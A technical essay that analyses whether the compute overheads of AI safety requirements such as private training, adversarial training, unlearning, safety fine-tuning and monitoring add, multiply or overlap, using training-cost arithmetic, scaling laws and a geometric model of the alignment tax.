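# How the compute costs of several AI safety requirements combine

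## Compute, overhead and the requirements in question

An AI developer may have to meet several safety requirements at once. The system may have to protect the privacy of people in its training data, withstand deliberate attacks, forget material on request, refuse dangerous questions, and be monitored while the public uses it. Each requirement takes compute, which is the arithmetic that computers do to train or run a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Researchers have estimated how much compute most of these requirements take individually, but they know much less about how much all of them take together.

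Suppose each of five requirements, taken alone, raises compute by 50%. If the increases add, the system needs 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times the compute of an unconstrained one. If they multiply, it needs 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 times. With a fixed amount of compute, the training run would have to shrink to 29% of its former size in the first case and 13% in the second. If one piece of work can serve two requirements, the total is less than 3.5 times.

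### How training works and what it costs

A neural network, the kind of program behind almost all current AI systems, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and large models have billions of them. During training, the computer runs some examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then works backward through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error (the backward pass). The list of these effects is the gradient. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new examples.

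A language model goes through this process in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards for good answers. It uses less compute but a lot of human labour. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only forward passes.

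Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, derives the factor of 6. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOPs. The backward pass adds 4 because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate values between layers, and each set of gradients takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The European Commission (2025) gives the same rule to developers who must work out whether their models cross the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. In one of its examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

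The rule is approximate. It leaves out the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, and the more detailed counts in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) are 12% to 20% higher for the Llama 2 models. The rule also needs adapting for training by reward, because the model first has to write the answers it will learn from, and often a frozen reference copy has to score them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for each of those steps in addition to the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter, so each token takes about 10 FLOPs per parameter.

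An overhead factor is the compute with a requirement divided by the compute without it, so 1.2× means 20% more. Much of the rule's error cancels if both counts leave out the same things. Each factor applies to a particular stage, so a requirement that multiplies fine-tuning compute by 1.5 raises total training compute by only 1% if fine-tuning made up 2% of it.

### The five requirements

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them for strangers. Private training protects the people whose words or records are in that data, usually by guaranteeing differential privacy (DP). Under the standard definition, given in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results of the training procedure M, must satisfy Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ, where δ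 is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model with ε at most 2, so adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from δ. A record there is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and text that recurs in many sequences gets weaker protection. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise to the sum. The extra compute is needed at whichever training stage handles the sensitive data. Google's team applied the method to pretraining, which uses most of a model's data, because private fine-tuning cannot erase what the model has already memorised.

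Adversarial training prepares a model for people who try to make it fail. For an image classifier, the attack may be a change to the picture too slight for a person to notice. For a chatbot, it may be a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's refusals. The developer searches for inputs that defeat the model, trains it to handle them properly, and searches again, because the old attacks may not work on the changed model. Adversarial training is meant to protect the operator and anyone a successful attack would harm, but its assurance is looser than the guarantee of differential privacy, since a new kind of attack may still succeed. The extra compute is used during training, much of it for the search.

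Safety fine-tuning trains a finished base model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kinds they rate highly. The developer owes this behaviour to users and the wider public. Fine-tuning uses compute after pretraining, and the human ratings add a cost that FLOP counts don't include.

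Unlearning removes the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. Someone who withdraws their data wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. Retraining from scratch without those data reliably produces such a model but takes a lot of compute. When the target is hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, unlearning is meant to protect the public, and developers adjust the model until it no longer shows the ability. Most methods run at each deletion. Others also require preparation during the original training, for instance splitting the data among separate sub-models so that a later deletion affects only one of them. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore compares methods under two budgets, one for the deletion alone and one that includes the preparation. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) instead adds compute each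 time the model is used, because it leaves the large model unchanged and runs two small ones beside it.

Monitoring means checking the system while it is in use. The operator can screen requests and answers, read the reasoning that many models write before they reply, or track activity inside the network. These checks protect the public from misuse and malfunction, and they let the operator step in. A filter that reads text is often a second model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the extra compute as a drawback of filters. Every request uses this extra compute, so the total depends on how much people use the system, and figures for training compute don't include it.

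### Four measures of cost

Studies of these requirements report FLOPs, running time, money or lost capability, and one measure does not convert easily into another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that changing the measure of efficiency can reverse the ranking of model designs.

Anyone can calculate FLOPs from a model's design, whatever the hardware. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) lists what FLOPs leave out, including the time spent fetching data from memory, communication between chips, and the share of each chip's capacity in use. Running time reflects all of these, but it applies only to the set-up on which it was measured. Some studies therefore report several measures. For example, *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on images, records elapsed time, peak memory and chip utilisation separately.

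The European Commission's formula for compute in FLOPs multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve (utilisation). On 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second each, the run of 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs above takes about 42 hours at 50% utilisation. If a safety method makes the work less suited to the chips and utilisation drops to 25%, the run takes about 83 hours with the same number of FLOPs.

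DP-SGD slows training even though it does nearly the same number of multiplications. Ordinary training computes one combined gradient for a whole batch of examples, which suits chips that do thousands of operations in parallel. DP-SGD has to limit the size of each example's gradient before adding them up, so it needs them separately, and the chip loses much of its parallelism. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, traced most of the slowdown to the backward pass, which took about four times as long in their profile, and found that better software removed much of the slowdown. Some of that software does add arithmetic. *FlashDP* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. Some store every example's gradient, which mainly adds time because more data moves through memory. Others save memory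 by calculating gradients twice, which adds FLOPs as well as time.

There is probably no fixed rate for converting FLOPs into running time. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) repeated an older experiment on a far more powerful chip and again found that image-processing layers with equal FLOPs had different running times. The original study's correction formula for predicting time from FLOPs generally underestimated the jumps and oscillations in running time on the newer chip.

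Spending tracks running time fairly closely when a developer rents chips, but labour costs can weaken that link. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that data written by people cost a lot but require no compute, while machine-generated data cost little but require a lot of compute. The European Commission lets developers leave evaluations, attack testing and the training of reward models out of their reported training compute, so the reported total can omit a good part of the compute used for safety. Casper and colleagues would exempt all work done purely to reduce risks to society, but they want developers to justify the exemptions in an itemised report that others can audit.

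The fourth measure is the capability the model loses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Other writers use the phrase, or "safety tax", more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, includes how complicated a method is to implement. A "low tax" can therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

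### Adding, multiplying and overlapping

Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the overhead factors of the individual requirements, all for the same stage and in the same measure, and let F be the joint factor for meeting them all. Costs are additive when F = 1 + (f₁ − 1) + (f₂ − 1) + …, which means the joint extra cost equals the sum of the separate extra costs. They are multiplicative, or compounding, when F = f₁ × f₂ × …. Two requirements at 1.5× each have a joint factor of 2.0× if their costs are additive and 2.25× if they are multiplicative. The multiplicative factor is 0.25 higher because the second requirement's 50% overhead also applies to the first requirement's extra work.

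For small overheads the distinction hardly matters, and for large ones it decides nearly everything:

| Factor of each of five requirements | Joint factor if additive | Joint factor if multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.61 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.59 |
| 2 | 6 | 32 |

Compute overheads overlap when F is lower than the additive value, because some of the work serves more than one requirement. If each separate factor is the lowest possible for its requirement, F cannot be lower than the largest of them, since a system that meets all five requirements also meets the most compute-intensive one. F has no similar upper limit, because two methods that interfere with each other could together require more compute than even the product of their factors implies.

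### Equal effort and equal capability

Suppose a requirement adds 20% to the compute of every training step. A developer who runs the same number of steps as before uses 1.2 times as much compute. This overhead at fixed training effort is the easier figure to measure, because timing a few steps is enough. But the resulting model may be worse than one trained without the requirement. If it takes twice as many steps to reach the same capability, the capability-matched overhead is a factor of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Both figures are correct, but a table that mixes them is misleading.

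The gap is widest where a method degrades what the model learns, as the noise in private training does. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues timed only four training steps, which is enough to compare speed, and they note that larger batches and longer training can recover some of the lost accuracy but require more compute. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's private model performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The compute needed to close such a gap depends on how well the developer allocates it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that the division of compute between model size and data that suits ordinary training is far from the best one under differential privacy. A matched figure from a badly planned private run would therefore overstate the compute that privacy requires. With limited data and a strict ε, extra compute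 may never make up the loss, in which case there is no matched figure.

The level of safety also has to stay fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) separates the effort needed to reach a stated safety target from the capability lost in reaching it, and suggests expressing that loss as an equivalent amount of training compute, which would put the effort and the loss on one scale. This approach would also rule out treating a lenient privacy guarantee in one study and a strict one in another as the same requirement.

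### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers measured some of the figures in this field by training or running a model with and without a requirement and recording the difference. They calculated others from measurements, for example by counting FLOPs with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule or by extending curves fitted to small models to large ones. The rest are assumptions, and researchers very often assume how overheads combine. Cresswell reviewed work on five aspects of trustworthy AI, including privacy and robustness, and found that researchers typically try to improve one or two and rarely consider the effect on the others. The few who study pairs mostly ask whether one property damages the other, not how much compute the two require together.

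Canale looked for studies that directly measure how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target grows with model size, and found none. The paper's framework adds the burdens of different risks together, and Canale lists additivity among the hypotheses that real systems may violate.

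## When costs add and when they multiply

The compute costs of two requirements add if the requirements create extra work in different places. The costs multiply, at least in part, if one requirement makes the developer do the other's extra work more often. Canale had to assume that safety burdens add, but we can use the arithmetic of training to work out part of the answer.

### Requirements at different stages

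Total training compute is a sum over stages. For models of about 124 million parameters, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) writes the sum as

C = 6N(T_pre + T_mid) + 8N × T_rollout + 6N × T_mix,

where N is the number of parameters and each T is a number of tokens. T_pre and T_mid belong to pretraining and to midtraining, a further stage on a chosen body of text. T_rollout counts the tokens of answers that the model writes and then learns from during reinforcement learning, at 2N FLOPs each for writing and 6N for training. T_mix counts midtraining text added during that stage. Extra work on the answers leaves the pretraining term unchanged.

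Suppose a stage takes a share f of all compute, and a requirement multiplies the compute of that stage by m. The overhead factor for the whole run is then

F = 1 + f(m − 1).

If a stage uses a fraction f of the total compute and a requirement multiplies that stage's compute by m, the total grows by f(m − 1) of its original value. For example, a requirement that makes a stage use seven times as much compute, when that stage is 2% of the total, raises the total to 1 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.12 times the original. A second requirement at another stage adds its own f(m − 1), so the two increases add exactly.

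Two requirements at the same stage have to be combined before applying the formula. Suppose each multiplies the compute for that 2% stage by 7. If their overheads add, the stage takes 13 times as much compute and the whole run takes 1.24 times as much. If they multiply, the stage takes 49 times as much and the run 1.96 times as much. Compounding therefore still increases the compute for the whole run, though by a smaller factor than for the stage.

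Training stages vary widely in their share of total compute. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) describes a post-training method for an image model that scores eight candidate predictions per example and trains on the best. It used 0.715% as many updates as pretraining but 2.63% as much compute, because each update took about 3.7 times the usual arithmetic. By contrast, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, went to Cursor's own post-training. A requirement that multiplied the compute for that stage by 7 would multiply the total by 6.1. Pretraining is probably still the largest stage for most developers who train from scratch. It took most of the chip hours for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, and the theoretical model in *An Analytical Model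 of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives it the largest share of an optimally divided budget.

The rule has an exception because model size, N, appears in every term of the sum. A requirement that changes N at one stage also changes the cost of all later stages. Private training favours a much smaller model for a given amount of compute, so each token of later fine-tuning would take less compute. If a developer enlarges the model to recover lost capability, each later token would take more.

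### Inside one training step

Adversarial and private training can apply to the same stage, and even to the same step. Suppose one ordinary training pass, forward and backward on one example, takes 1 unit of compute time. Suppose also that the search for an attack on that example takes K = 10 passes, and that a private update takes 3.5 times as long as an ordinary one. Adversarial training alone then takes 10 + 1 = 11 units per example, and private training alone takes 3.5. A step that does both takes 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 units.

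That is exactly the additive value, 11 + 3.5 − 1. The product, 38.5, is far too high because it wrongly applies the slowdown from private training to the ten attack passes. Those passes calculate how changes to the *input* would affect the error, and they leave the model's parameters alone. Only the gradient that will change the parameters has to be clipped, meaning scaled down if it exceeds a set size.

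Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, set out how to do this without weakening the privacy guarantee. For each training image xᵢ, their method makes K altered copies, either by an attack search or by adding random noise. It calculates the gradient for the original and for every copy, averages the K + 1 gradients, and clips the average. Only then does it combine the examples and add the privacy noise:

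new parameters = old parameters − λ × [(1/B) × Σᵢ clip(average gradient over xᵢ and its copies) + noise],

where B is the number of examples in the batch and λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Everything that one person's image does to the model passes through a single clipped average. The guarantee is therefore the same whether there are no copies or fifty, and regardless of how an attack search produced them.

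This argument holds only if the search for each example uses only that example and the current model. Some attacks instead look for one alteration that fools the model on many images. If a developer used such an attack, it would mix people's data before the clipping, and the simple guarantee would no longer hold.

The 3.5 in the example refers to running time, since a private update needs few extra FLOPs. In timings, much of the slowdown comes from per-example clipping. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) describes a private method that randomises the model's output probabilities and doesn't need this clipping. On a small image classifier, 200 steps took about 30 seconds with this method and about 60 seconds with DP-SGD.

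Counting each attack pass as 1 slightly overestimates its compute. An attack doesn't use the parameter gradients, which account for 2 of the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter, so an attack pass needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a training pass. Counting it as two-thirds would lower the compute estimate for adversarial training, but the combined compute would still be additive.

The overheads of the same two requirements can add or multiply, depending on how the developer meets them. Suppose the developer skips the attack search and trains on each original example plus ten randomly altered copies. Without privacy, this takes 11 times the compute of ordinary training. If every copy goes through the slower private calculation, the total is the full product, 11 × 3.5 = 38.5. Software that handles the copies together and adds the private overhead only once per original example could reduce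 the total to 11 + 2.5 = 13.5. Wu and colleagues warn that copies drastically increase the time and memory that private training takes, and recommend using as few as possible.

### When one requirement needs more passes

So far both requirements have used the same number of examples. Private training usually needs more, because a larger batch makes the privacy noise smaller relative to the signal.

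Suppose privacy needs ten times as many example passes. The compute cost of private training alone rises to 10 × 3.5 = 35, while that of adversarial training alone stays at 11. If the developer attacks every example, the joint cost is 10 × (10 + 3.5) = 135.

| Illustration | Adversarial alone | Private alone | Additive value | Joint cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes, running time | 11 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 38.5 |
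| Ten times the passes, running time | 11 | 35 | 45 | 135 | 385 |
| Ten times the passes, FLOPs | 11 | 10 | 20 | 110 | 110 |

In general, let n be the factor by which privacy increases the number of passes, K the number of attack passes per example, and p the relative cost of a private update. The joint cost is n(K + p). It exceeds the additive value by (n − 1)K, which is 90 here, because the developer repeats the attack search on all the extra examples. It is less than the product by nK(p − 1), which is 250 here, because the attack passes don't use the slow private update.

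When cost is counted in FLOPs, p is about 1 and that shortfall disappears, so the joint cost is 10 × 11 = 110. A study that counted arithmetic would therefore find that the two requirements multiply, while one that timed the same training would find a joint cost between the sum and the product.

Much of this depends on whether the model needs to see an attack on every example. If attacking one example in ten were enough, the joint running time would be 10 × (1 + 3.5) = 45, and the costs would add again. This would happen if robustness required a fixed number of attacked examples, however many examples privacy required. Finding out requires an experiment that varies the share of attacked examples under a fixed privacy guarantee and measures how robust the model becomes.

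### The cost of regaining lost capability

Working out a capability-matched cost takes a measure of capability. For language models, researchers usually use the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. Over a wide range of sizes, loss falls with compute C roughly as

L = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a curve of this kind to express improvements in training methods as multiples of compute. The same conversion works in reverse for a requirement that makes the model worse.

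Estimates of α agree fairly well. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) starts from the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how to divide compute between model size and data. One term of the formula is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power a, and another to data raised to the power b. If the developer divides compute optimally, α = ab/(a + b). The original constants give about 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the study's plots, and the corrected constants give about 0.178. A theoretical argument in *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) gives one-sixth, or about 0.167.

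Other studies report exponents near 0.05, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that those exponents describe the total loss, while Chinchilla's describes only the reducible loss. A 25% increase in reducible loss converts to about 4.4 times the compute at α = 0.15, but using 0.05 by mistake gives 87 times.

Suppose first that a requirement multiplies the reducible loss by k at every scale. Regaining the old loss then takes k^(1/α) times the compute. Two requirements with factors k₁ and k₂ take

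(k₁ × k₂)^(1/α) = k₁^(1/α) × k₂^(1/α),

which is exactly the product of the separate costs.

Two requirements can together need more compute than the product of their separate multipliers if each adds a fixed amount to the loss that extra compute can't reduce. Suppose each adds 20% of the original reducible loss. To get back to the original total loss, the developer must shrink the ordinary reducible loss to 80% of its original size for one requirement and to 60% for both. At α = 0.15, meeting one requirement takes 0.8^(−1/0.15), or 4.4 times the compute, and meeting both takes 0.6^(−1/0.15), or about 30 times. Multiplying the two separate figures would give only 19.6.

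| Value of α | One requirement | Product for two | Two fixed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.4× | 19.6× | 30× |
| 1/6 | 3.8× | 14.6× | 21× |
| 0.178 | 3.5× | 12.3× | 18× |

The gap widens quickly with each added requirement. At α = 0.15, offsetting three such losses takes about 450 times the compute and offsetting four takes about 46,000 times, whereas multiplying the individual factors gives 87 and 384. Five such losses use up the whole reducible loss, so no amount of compute can offset them.

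Twenty percent of the reducible loss is a small fraction of the total loss. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.157 is reducible. A fifth of that is 0.031, or 1.6% of the total loss, and making it up would take 3.5 times the compute. With the original Chinchilla constants, making up the same 0.031 would take only about 2.6 times the compute, because that fit has a lower irreducible loss and so leaves more loss to reduce. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists the choice of irreducible loss among its main sources of uncertainty, and the same uncertainty affects any estimate of how much extra compute safety requires.

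A fixed increase in loss also takes more compute to offset as models grow. Offsetting an increase of 0.031 takes 3.5 times the compute at that size, but would take about 30 times for a model trained with 100 times as much compute, because the reducible loss is smaller and 0.031 is almost half of it. Offsetting an increase proportional to the reducible loss requires the same multiple of compute at both sizes.

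We don't know which kind of loss real safety requirements cause, but Liu and Gore give some reason to expect proportional ones. They argue that exponents such as α come from general features of language models and their training, while details of the data and design change only the coefficients. Their formula has one coefficient for the data term and one for model size. If a requirement multiplied the data coefficient by a, and the developer then rebalanced model size and data, the reducible loss would be multiplied by √a and the matched compute by a³. Another requirement that multiplied the model-size coefficient by b would multiply the matched compute by b³, and both together would multiply it by a³b³, again an exact product. Liu and Gore did not test their hypothesis on safety requirements, so this is an extension of it.

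However, a formula with a proportional loss would not fit differential privacy. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, extra compute eventually yields almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

Extra steps to regain capability also repeat all the work in each step. If the joint compute cost per step is 13.5 and the developer needs 19.6 times as many steps, the total is about 265. The costs add within each step, but the number of steps still multiplies their sum. The factor of 19.6 must exclude the extra passes that privacy needs, or the calculation counts them twice.

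### Repeated runs and shared work

Developers usually train a model more than once to compare settings, and each trial must include the safety requirement for its result to be informative. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) found that, in the settings it tested, the learning rate that suited ordinary accuracy was a poor choice for robustness. At the highest learning rate, a private image classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures but only 27% under attack. At a rate 32 times lower, it reached 89.5% on unaltered pictures and 81% under attack. A developer who had already tuned the model for privacy would have to tune it again for robustness.

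If each requirement adds one setting with five values to try, and the best value of one depends on the other, tuning them together takes 25 runs instead of five each. The number of runs multiplies the compute per run, so at 13.5 times the ordinary compute per run, the search takes about 338 times the compute of one ordinary run. Tuning on small models takes much less, since 25 trials at 1% of the full size add only a quarter of a full run. Better methods can also remove a setting. Bu and Zhang found that they could fix the clipping limit near zero and tune only the learning rate, which would reduce a search over eight values of each from 64 runs to eight.

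Trial runs account for a large part of real spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. Final runs may account for a larger share of FLOPs than of spending, because experiments often use chips less efficiently.

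The stage-share formula applies here too. If only the final run carried a joint overhead of 13.5×, total R&D spending would rise by a factor of about 2.2 at OpenAI's final-run share and 3.8 at MiniMax's. If every experiment carried it too, the factor would be the full 13.5. An estimate that covers only the final run can therefore misstate total spending by a lot, even if its overhead factor is right.

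Sharing work instead brings the combined compute below the additive value. Suppose two requirements, such as resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of disguised requests for dangerous information, each need ten attack passes per example. Each requirement alone takes 11 times the baseline compute. If a single search finds examples that serve both, the two together still take 11 times the baseline, compared with 21 times if the extra compute added and 121 times if the factors multiplied. In general, if the requirements separately add e₁ and e₂ to a baseline of 1, and s is the work they share, the joint factor is 1 + e₁ + e₂ − s.

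One requirement may also partly satisfy another without extra work. Bu and Zhang found that private training alone made some of their image classifiers more robust, which could let a developer do less adversarial training. Differential privacy may also overlap with unlearning, because a private model is already close to one trained without a given record. But when ten records are deleted, the limit on how much the probability of any outcome can change grows from a factor of e^ε to e^(10ε). At ε = 2 this is almost 500 million, so large deletions would still need a separate unlearning method.

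### A test with four runs

Four runs can show how the compute costs of two requirements combine: one with neither requirement, one with each alone, and one with both. If the runs cost C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₁₂ respectively, then C₁₂ = C₁ + C₂ − C₀ when the costs add, and C₁₂ = C₁ × C₂ / C₀ when they multiply. When the costs overlap, C₁₂ is below the additive value.

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, trained all four versions of small image classifiers, but compared their losses and accuracy rather than their compute. Comparing compute requires a few more controls. The joint run must meet the same privacy guarantee and robustness target as the separate runs, and the developer should tune each version separately and report both FLOPs and running time. Measuring a capability-matched cost also requires several runs of each version at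 different amounts of compute, so that the researcher can estimate how much compute it takes to reach the target loss.

The test is most informative when overheads are large. At 1.1× each, the two rules give nearly the same total, and ordinary variation in running time could hide the difference. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of requirements. Testing every combination of five requirements takes 32 versions, while testing only the pairs takes 16: one with no requirement, five with one and ten with two.

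Each rule calls for a different quantity to measure in the four versions:

| How the costs arise | Expected rule | What to measure in the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Work at different stages, same model size | Additive | FLOPs summed over all stages |
| Separate operations in one step, such as an attack search and a private update | Additive | Running time per step, with the same batch |
| Many altered copies that all go through the private update | Between additive and multiplicative | Running time per step, repeated with more copies |
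| Privacy needs more passes, and every pass includes an attack | Multiplicative in FLOPs, lower in running time | Total FLOPs and time to reach fixed privacy and robustness targets |
| Each requirement multiplies the reducible loss | Multiplicative | Compute to reach the same loss, at two or more model sizes |
| Each requirement adds a fixed loss | More than multiplicative | The same, checking whether the factor rises with size |
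| Settings that interact and need joint tuning | Multiplicative in the number of runs | Compute of all runs, including discarded ones |
| One piece of work serves both requirements | Overlapping | Total compute, counting the shared work once |

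## Mathematical models of several objectives trained into one model

Mathematical models can predict how two requirements interact before anyone trains a system to meet both. One recent model treats safety and capability as directions inside a neural network. It measures how far training has to move the network, which for two safety objectives depends on the angle between their directions. A separate body of statistical theory covers learning from data that are both private and partly corrupted. It measures error, or the amount of data needed to reduce it, and like the geometric model it does not count FLOPs.

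### Safety and capability as directions

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. We can think of this list as a point in d-dimensional space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, as a direction in that space. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) uses this hypothesis to define the alignment tax mathematically.

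Let v be the safety direction and c a capability direction, the direction in which a small move raises some capability score fastest. Both have length 1. Safety training shifts the network's representations by δ. The safety gain is the part of δ that points along v, and the capability change is the part along c. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, and for small shifts this penalty grows with the squared length of δ, so Young limits that length to a budget B.

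If the angle between v and c is α, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²).

The first term is the safety gain that comes with the capability change. The second is the safety the developer can gain by using the rest of the budget at right angles to c. If capability must not change, ΔC is 0 and the largest possible safety gain is B sin α, which is B at 90° and about 87% of B at 60°.

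Young's tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the projection of the unit safety direction v onto the space spanned by all the capability directions. With one capability, τ is cos²α, where α is the angle between v and that capability's direction. If every capability is held fixed, the largest possible safety gain is B√(1 − τ), where B is the limit on the size of the shift. A given safety gain then requires a squared shift 1/(1 − τ) times as large as it would without that constraint, or about 1.33 times as large when τ = 0.25.

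Squaring removes the sign, so τ does not show whether a safety gain raises or lowers capability. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but moving one unit along the safety direction raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. Young describes τ = 1 as the case where any safety gain requires a capability loss, which is true at 180° but not at 0°, where safety and capability rise together. The rate measures the safety given up to hold capability exactly constant, so it overstates the loss for a developer who would be happy to see capability improve.

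Young then splits the tax rate into two parts, τ = τ₀ + R(d). The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasion and manipulation, for example, both require a model of what the reader believes, so a wider network would probably not separate them. The other part, R(d), comes from crowding. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions can't all be perpendicular. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions, crowding adds about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 such capabilities, this is 0.024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.006 at 16,384. But this part doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width.

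A developer could test these predictions by measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models and checking whether it keeps falling as width increases or levels off. Young leaves that experiment to future work.

### Two safety objectives

The same geometry applies to two safety objectives. Let θ be the angle between them, after removing any part of either along a capability the developer is holding fixed. Young shows that, for a given budget, the largest equal gain on both objectives is cos(θ/2) times the gain the developer could achieve on either one alone.

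We can turn this around to get a cost. Suppose one unit of gain on either objective alone takes a squared shift of 1. The shortest shift that gains one unit on both runs midway between the two directions, and its squared length is

1/cos²(θ/2) = 2/(1 + cos θ).

The figures below are calculations from Young's model, and nobody has measured them in a trained network.

| Angle between objectives | Squared shift for both | Length of shift for both |
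|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 2 | 1.41 |
| 120° | 4 | 2 |
| 150° | 14.9 | 3.9 |

The squared shifts needed for each objective separately sum to 2. The squared shift needed for both together is less than 2 when the angle between the objectives is below 90°, equal to 2 at 90°, and greater than 2 above 90°. At 180°, no shift improves both objectives.

The crossover angle depends on how the shift is measured. The squared length is the natural measure for the drift penalty, but compute might not be proportional to it. If each training step moved the network a fixed distance in a straight line, compute would be proportional to the length itself, and the separate amounts of compute would add at 120° rather than 90°. Young's model doesn't include training steps, so we can't use it to determine which measure better matches compute.

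Mild conflicts also matter much more when there are many objectives. If n objectives all lie at the same angle θ to one another, gaining one unit on each requires a squared shift of n/(1 + (n − 1) cos θ). At 101.5°, two objectives require 2.5, slightly more than the additive 2, but five require 25 instead of 5. At about 104.5°, no shift can improve all five.

Holding a capability fixed can create or relieve a conflict between two objectives. For example, suppose two objectives are at right angles and each has a tax rate of 0.25 on the same capability. With the capability fixed, each objective alone requires a squared shift of 1.33, for a total of 2.67. If one objective would raise the capability and the other would lower it, the side effects cancel and both together require only 2. If both would lower it, they require 4. Young describes the case where the effects cancel as one where preserving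 a capability improves the trade-off between safety objectives. However, the pair would also require 2 without the constraint, so the improvement is only relative to the total of the separate squared shifts.

Young also gives an upper limit on equal improvement for objectives with different tax rates, but the limit is too low. With tax rates of 0.75 and 0, an angle of 90° and a budget of 1, the formula allows a gain of at most 0.35 on each. A shift tilted toward the harder objective achieves 0.45 on each.

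### When the joint tax exceeds the sum

A developer normally wants to preserve many capabilities at once. Young notes that the joint tax can be less than the sum of the separate taxes because capabilities may overlap. A two-dimensional example shows that it can also be much larger than the sum.

Suppose one capability direction is (1, 0) and the other lies 10° away, at (0.98, 0.17). If the safety direction is (1, 0), the separate tax rates are 1 and 0.97, which sum to 1.97, while the joint rate is 1, as Young's remark would suggest. If the safety direction is instead (0, 1), the separate rates are 0 and 0.03, but the joint rate is still 1, because holding both capabilities fixed rules out every movement in the plane, including movement in the safety direction.

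This extreme result depends on preserving both capabilities exactly. One unit of movement along (0, 1) leaves the first capability unchanged and changes the second by only 0.17, which a developer might well accept. But the result still means that the sum of the per-task tax rates isn't an upper limit on the total. Young's result about width avoids this problem by assuming that the capability directions are nearly perpendicular.

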